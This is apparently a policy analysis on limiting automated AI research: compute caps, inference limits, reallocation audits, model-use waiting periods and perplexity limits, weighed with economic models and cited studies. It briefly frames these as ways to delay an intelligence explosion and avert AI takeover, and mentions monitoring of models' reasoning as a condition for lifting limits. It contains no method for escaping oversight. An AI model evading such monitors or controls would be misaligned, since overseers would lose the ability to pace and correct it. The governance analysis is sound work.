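Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. If ρ for AI research were −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, AI progress could reach only about six times its present pace. Forethought argues that AI research could speed up more than this. Extra workers in a washing-machine factory can do little without more machines, but extra AI researchers can design smaller trials, stop failing ones early and choose better ones to run.

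The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, but an equally good reason not to be confident that they are too low. Economists tend to find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research within weeks.

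The manufacturing estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become more capable. Forethought cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Such improvements would help a capped company less than an uncapped one, because the capped company may have to use its extra inference just to match a better-trained model.

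Finally, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) by a factor of 100,000 in under a year.

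Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table above and would make an explosion at least possible.

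But large models may need large experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced experiment compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × K ÷ T,

where T is the compute used to train those models and x allows for learning from smaller trials. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises, and an explosion is very unlikely.

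Neither estimate deserves much weight. The staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The second version is especially sensitive to changes in the ratio, because a constant ratio means a constant number of near-frontier experiments.

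If the second version is right, a cap would ease the bottleneck. When experiment compute triples every year and training runs grow fivefold, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by 40 per cent a year. That number would instead double each year if a cap limited the growth of training runs to 1.5-fold, and triple if the cap fixed their maximum size. Researchers could then test more and more of their ideas at full size instead of guessing from small trials which ones will work in a large run.

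Forethought doubts that experiments of this size are essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Companies could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress continued. A sceptic could reply that much of that progress came from the growth of training runs.

### Do better methods depend on larger training runs?

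*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other published innovations added less than another factor of ten.

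They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older type they replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of accuracy and about a 29th to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP:

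| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7x |
| Innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain over those 11 years might have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

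Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulation or anything else that limits compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably. A company would miss the larger gains that its existing methods give at greater scale. It could also overlook new methods, because one that is excellent at large scale may look ordinary in a small trial.

The evidence that past progress favoured large scales is suggestive. Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show it conclusively, which seems too strong. The largest models in those experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so most of the 352-fold figure is extrapolation. The work also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had searched data on published models for improvements that grow with scale and found that they contributed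 little. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues test this more directly, because they compare the two designs under similar conditions.

Capping training compute at a large scale is also very different from working at a small one. A company limited to 10^26 FLOP would keep the transformer's full advantage at that scale, and it would get the full benefit of any new design it found with a similar advantage there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, capability gains at a fixed training budget may be much larger for larger budgets. A ceiling near the frontier could therefore leave far more room for better methods than one at 10^24 FLOP.

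Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how a freeze might still bring progress to a halt. Suppose capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. A capped company could keep finding better methods after that, but it couldn't use them. If the cap were later raised, many of those methods might become useful at once.

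They also suggest an explanation more hopeful for the company, that researchers found methods suited to ever larger runs because they were planning such runs. Under a lasting cap, the same researchers would have strong reason to look for methods that get more out of a limited run, as university groups with few chips already do. No leading company has worked under such a limit, so we can't tell from the historical record how well they would succeed.

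### How strong is the feedback now?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the return to research will be about 1.2 when AI can fully automate the work. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it in several steps.

| Adjustment | R afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements in post-training | 4 |
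| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as methods improve | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and think it about 60 per cent likely that progress would accelerate. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 matters most for a cap, because it accounts for easy improvements that researchers may have found at each new scale. They based it on two measurements of how quickly image-recognition methods doubled in efficiency. The doubling time was nine months in one and 16 months in the other, which tracked a fixed level of performance.

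Davidson and Houlden's allowance for experiments looks small, cutting R only from 4 to 3. If ρ is zero, Whitfill and Wu's middle condition amounts to (1 − γ) × R > 1, so R should be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. Using one-third as labour's share would cut R from 4 to 1.3 instead of 3, and the remaining adjustments would take it well below 1. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the company's automated researchers need additional experiments.

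The starting figure is uncertain too. Analysts usually measure research effort by counting papers or staff, but counts of papers in one field omit ideas borrowed from other fields, and counts of company staff omit academic work. The growth models were also designed for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might expand the research workforce a thousandfold.

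Cunningham and colleagues use more recent data. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable. Doubling algorithmic efficiency should then add about 4.5 points. In recent years research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1. This means research effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. For the 4.5 points to double research effort, each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

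To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives 9 per cent per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, and progress would slow without more people or chips. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but that the benefit per point has been rising.

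The threshold could easily be wrong. It is based on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which covers pre-training alone. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for all parts of training. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent from the staff survey.

By contrast, METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI raised the company's overall pace about 1.7-fold. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 3 per cent per point, below either threshold. The periods don't match exactly, but the evidence that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining seems somewhat better than the evidence that it is.

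AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and inference for research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### A jump, a faster pace or an explosion?

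Suppose that before automation, a company's research labour, experiment compute and the efficiency of its methods all triple every year. Its training runs stay at a fixed compute ceiling, and R is 1. The effect of AI systems taking over the research then depends mainly on ρ.

If ρ is −0.2, automation produces a one-time jump in progress, because labour soon becomes so plentiful that adding more makes no difference. Research effort rises to as much as 32 times what it would have been, then grows only as fast as experiment compute, which triples each year. The company's methods end up as much as 32 times better than they would have been, a gain equal to about three years of progress at the old rate, and then improve at that rate again. If expensive inference limited labour to 100 times what it would have been, the jump would be sixfold, or about 1.6 years of progress.

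If ρ is zero and labour and experiments have equal weight, progress speeds up but settles at a steady ninefold a year. Ninefold better methods and three times as many chips give the company 27 times as much labour each year, while its experiment compute triples. Combined effort therefore grows by a factor of √(27 × 3) = 9, just enough to sustain the ninefold improvement. This result depends on the company continuing to buy chips, and it also depends heavily on R. At R = 0.5, automation would raise annual progress only from 1.7-fold to 2.1-fold.

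For acceleration to sustain itself, R has to exceed 2 if ρ is zero and the weights are equal, or 1 if ρ is above zero. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, even if the company stops buying chips.

A temporary speedup could at first look like self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the compute, overall efficiency can only double, even if AI reduces its part's compute to zero. Likewise, chip code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. AI might greatly speed up such easily checked work, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the rest. METR's speedrun test, in which agents soon ran out of easy improvements, may be an early example.

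A cap on training runs would leave two other sources of growth in place. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which the company could still use for agents and experiments. Methods that make inference cheaper also enlarge the automated workforce without any training. Cunningham and colleagues show that adding this second loop can produce an intelligence explosion even when the main loop alone would not. They think the second loop is currently weak because the benefit of spending more on agents diminishes quickly.

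On the evidence so far, a one-time jump or moderately faster progress looks more likely than an explosion in the first years of a cap. That could change if companies learn to get reliable answers from much smaller experiments, which would push ρ towards zero or above.

### How far could methods improve before they met the cap?

A company limited to training runs of 10^27 FLOP would need methods 1,000 times as efficient to match a 10^30 FLOP run that uses today's methods. Reaching that would take about six years if efficiency tripled each year, and about three if it grew ninefold each year.

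Davidson and Houlden expect the final limits to be much further away. They cite an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP. If the first fully automated researcher took 10^28 FLOP to train, it would learn about four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Human learning could also be improved on, since people see relatively little data and spend only a small part of their lives studying what they later work on. Combining the gap with humans and the room to improve on human learning, Davidson and Houlden estimate that learning efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, though they describe much of this as guesswork.

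Even six orders of magnitude of improvement would make up for more than eight years of fivefold annual growth in training compute, but only if the improvements worked at the permitted scale. In the extreme case where capability stops rising once A equals T, the company would gain much less. The estimate for human learning happens to equal MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so if it is right, even that ceiling wouldn't make an expert-level AI researcher physically impossible. But the estimate leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, and nobody knows how to train a model as efficiently as the brain learns.

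Time is probably a tighter constraint than these limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. In their model, a smaller initial speed-up slows the whole process proportionally. If slow, expensive inference reduced the initial speed-up from their median of 8 to the 1.8 calculated above, progress that would have taken one year would take about four and a half, unless the company could first train much of the extra reasoning back into its model.

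## Which limits would also cover inference used for AI research?

A limit covers the agents that do AI research only if it applies to a company's internal use of compute or to the research itself. Limits on training compute don't restrict those agents, even if the limits also count post-training and the generation of training data. A limit on internal use could leave more computing power for customers, but auditors would have to see much more of what happens inside AI companies.

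### What could a limit count?

A company that uses agents to improve its models spends compute on the final pre-training run, post-training, generating training data, running the agents, and experiments. A limit can cover any of these uses.

| What the limit counts | Research inference that stays free | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | all of it | customers wait longer for better models |
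| Post-training as well | all of it, but the company can train fewer results into its model | existing models improve more slowly too |
| Generation of training data as well | agents that write code, plan experiments and analyse results | little more |
| Internal agents | only what fits under the limit | small, if the rule exempts work on products |
| Experiments | all of it, but agents can test fewer ideas | product and safety tests may suffer |

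Agents and experiments depend on each other, and limiting both slows research more than limiting only one. In the formula above for the pace of research, with ρ at −0.2 and 100 times today's research labour, research goes 6 times as fast as today. Cutting experiment compute to a quarter reduces that to 2.1 times, cutting the agents to a quarter reduces it to 3.9 times, and making both cuts reduces it to 1.5 times. A government that believes experiments are the bottleneck should therefore worry more about experiments than agents. If agents can easily replace experiments, the limit on agents matters more.

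### MIRI's thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the strictest detailed proposal. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require neither for smaller runs.

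A third threshold bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. It is meant to restrict how much further developers can improve models that predate the agreement, many of which already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

None of the three thresholds limits inference. The agreement deliberately lets people keep using existing AI, and chip monitoring is meant first to determine whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Research agents built on an existing model would pass that check. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. Those methods suit human researchers, so as agents take over more of the work, inspectors would need records of what the agents did.

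Users would keep today's systems but give up most of the improvements they could otherwise expect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a developer couldn't make even that model again without better methods. The agreement would also require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. This would affect many universities and small firms that aren't involved in frontier AI.

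### Does generating training data count?

A limit can be much stricter if it counts inference used to make training data. In the self-training example above, each round took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate attempts at hard problems and 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train on the successes. The company couldn't finish one round if MIRI's post-training limit counted both, but it could finish 16 if the limit counted only the training.

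The rule also has to cover failed attempts. Only 1 per cent of the attempts in the example succeeded, so counting compute for only the successful ones would add 2 × 10^21 FLOP per round, and the company could do 12 rounds.

The EU AI Act defines training compute broadly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes Article 51, which applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, if its purpose is to improve the model before deployment. The model in the example started at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so under this definition it would cross the threshold during its fifth round of self-training, compared with its 167th if only the training step counted.

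Even this broad count leaves out most inference used for AI research, such as inference by an agent that finds a better optimiser but produces no training data.

### Could a rule limit inference directly?

Toby Ord has suggested a lower training threshold for models prepared for heavy inference. By his rule of thumb above, 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the training compute. If the threshold for other models were 10^25 FLOP, the equivalent threshold for models using 100 times the inference would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

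A lower threshold for models that reason at length would correct for the extra ability each model gets from inference, but it wouldn't restrict how many copies a company ran for research. Nearly all leading models now reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon apply to almost every frontier model.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limiting the rate of inference as well as the amount of training. He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and computation above 10^20 FLOP per second, and regulate systems from 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those of other proposals.

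The effect of such a limit on research depends on what counts as one system. If all of a company's research agents count together, regulation would begin at about 1,500 automated researchers and the ban at about 150,000, under the earlier assumptions of 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 50 tokens per researcher-second and an inference multiplier of 66. If each copy counts separately, the limit would never apply, because a copy producing 750 tokens per second uses less than two millionths of the banned rate.

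A limit that counts every copy together would also affect ordinary customers. If OpenAI used half of its chips to serve customers at the end of 2025, and each ran at a tenth of its maximum speed, that service alone would have used almost 10^20 FLOP per second. A limit on the company's total rate could therefore stop its public service from growing while still allowing many research agents to run. To avoid this, regulators would have to consider what the inference is used for.

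### Limiting the share of compute used for research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. For example, companies might have to give at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research. They would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. This would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training runs, experiments and the agents working on them. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, since a company has little reason to do secret capability research in a programme whose results it must publish.

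Larsen and Dean (2026) developed a more detailed version in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then limit the share that goes to improving capabilities, which includes experiments, data generation, training and any internal inference that supports them. It also includes serving customers when the company trains on the resulting data.

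The process starts with a log of every job, its chip-hours, and who or what started it. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company adds up the hours, adjusted for the speed of each type of chip. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities.

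They illustrate the result with two example disclosures.

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These percentages are invented for illustration. Customer data used in training brings the capability share to 66 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Customers would get more than twice as much compute as before, so this limit should make ordinary use cheaper in the short run, but their models would improve more slowly.

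### Would it delay an intelligence explosion by a year?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more lasting. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

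The estimate depends on how much research slows down when it has less compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, if the share of a company's compute used for capabilities falls from the example's 66 per cent to 15 per cent, a factor of 4.4, progress slows by a factor of about 2.8. A year's delay would then mean that an explosion that would have taken about six and a half months takes eighteen and a half. The same limit would delay a slower explosion by longer.

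The growth in chips provides a second check on the figure. A limit on research's share of compute still lets the amount of research compute rise as the company expands. OpenAI's capacity, measured in power, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 15 per cent of next year's capacity equals 45 per cent of this year's, so the limit puts research compute about 16 months behind where it would have been. That is somewhat longer than Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, though progress also depends on people and better methods. Research compute would stop growing only if the permitted share fell every year.

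Both checks assume that every company that matters obeys the limit and that auditors can measure the share accurately. Neither accounts for companies making better use of their remaining research compute. Under a tight limit, companies would presumably drop their least useful experiments first, which would shorten the delay.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

Another type of limit controls which models a company may use for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days.

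Earlier figures give a rough estimate of the effect. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 16 points a year, and each point seems to add 3 to 9 per cent to a company's research effort.

| Wait | Points behind the newest model | Research effort lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 2% to 5% |
| 60 to 90 days | 2.6 to 3.9 | 7% to 29% |
| 9 months | 12 | 30% to 64% |

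A 14-day wait therefore has very little effect at the current rate of progress. It would have more if progress sped up, because the newest model would be further ahead of the one in use. The wait needn't affect customers, since the company could still sell them the new model immediately.

But this kind of rule doesn't limit the amount of inference. A company could spend more inference on its older model to recover some of what it lost. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, extra thinking brought Opus 5.0 close to Opus 5.5. That might make up for a short wait, but a nine-month gap would be much harder to close.

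### Limits on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI and its competitors would limit the models that research produces, regardless of the compute used. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To move on, they would have to meet a concrete condition, such as having a successor to today's monitoring of models' chains of reasoning.

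A perplexity limit closes a gap in a training-compute cap. If research agents find a way to pre-train a much better model with the same FLOP, the company can build it under the cap but not under the perplexity limit. Pachocki is particularly worried about that kind of discovery. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pre-training advances as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics.

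But the limit doesn't restrict post-training, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit as part of a wider set of rules. They want technical auditors to check that companies don't game the measure, and would add a restriction on research into better pre-training methods.

Without that restriction, companies would keep finding methods they weren't allowed to use. If the limit were later lifted, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Ordinary users would lose little at first, because existing models and improvements in post-training would stay available.

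A perplexity limit and a cap on all training compute would be considerably stronger together than either alone. Together they would block better base models and restrict the reinforcement learning that might replace them. Agents could still do unlimited research, but they would have fewer ways to turn it into better models.

### Can auditors tell research from other work?

Dean and Larsen admit that capability work is hard to define precisely. The same coding agent may fix a bug in a customer product and speed up a training program, and a better debugging tool helps with both. Dean and Larsen count any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, including these mixed cases. They argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter as long as nothing outside it has a large effect on capabilities.

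They don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they believe additional checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the limit allows. By the AI Futures rule above, its research would go about a quarter faster than intended. That error is significant, but most of the slowdown would remain.

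Safety research makes the boundary harder to draw because it uses the same agents and sometimes makes models more capable. Under Larsen and Dean's broad definition, a safety project that also improved capabilities would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the permitted 15 per cent. A company might drop the project even if it was the best safety project it had. Reserving compute for published safety work, as the AI Futures Project suggests, protects such projects better. In its example, safety gets a quarter of all compute, whereas Anthropic gave safety about 6 per cent of its research compute in the week it measured. But publishing all this work could spread methods that help other developers build more capable models.

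### How intrusive would auditing be?

Counting the FLOP in a large training run requires fairly little information, but auditing internal inference means checking who ran each agent, which model and data it used, and often the full transcript of its work. Dean and Larsen would exclude transcripts from customers whose agreements forbid keeping their data, but the auditor would still see many of the company's most valuable secrets.

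Experience with voluntary access suggests that companies will resist. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A legal duty to provide access might change this, though it would need strong protection against leaks. Scher and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information as a drawback of their own agreement.

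Auditors could start with less sensitive figures, such as the amount and allocation of compute. Scientific advisers to the UN thought these could be verified now or in the near future (*Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). But knowing that a company used 10 per cent of its chips for internal inference wouldn't show how much of that inference was for AI research.

An international limit would need still more inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They think inspectors could control declared facilities at almost any compute threshold, by switching them off if necessary, but that undeclared chips get harder to find as the threshold falls. This is a serious problem for limits on inference, because inference doesn't need all its chips in one place. A domestic rule for a few large companies avoids some of this difficulty, because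 their main data centres are already known.

### Other costs of slowing research

Limiting research compute leaves a company with chips it can quickly turn back to research. In the 15 per cent example, ending the limit would immediately multiply capability compute by 4.4, and by more if the company had bought chips in the meantime. Forethought makes a similar objection to a US-China agreement that would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing capacity kept growing. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute, so if the agreement then failed, an intelligence explosion would go 25 times as fast. Larsen and colleagues defend limits in general, arguing that the time gained may matter more than the faster progress later, and that governments could lift a limit gradually.

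A limit that applied only in the United States would also reduce the American lead over China, though perhaps by less than one would expect, because slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The article concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

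Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Only after companies passed that point would they be given incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. This would leave ordinary research alone for longer, but regulators would need a way to measure companies' internal AI use before companies reached the threshold. They would therefore have to start building an audit system well before they knew whether they needed a limit.
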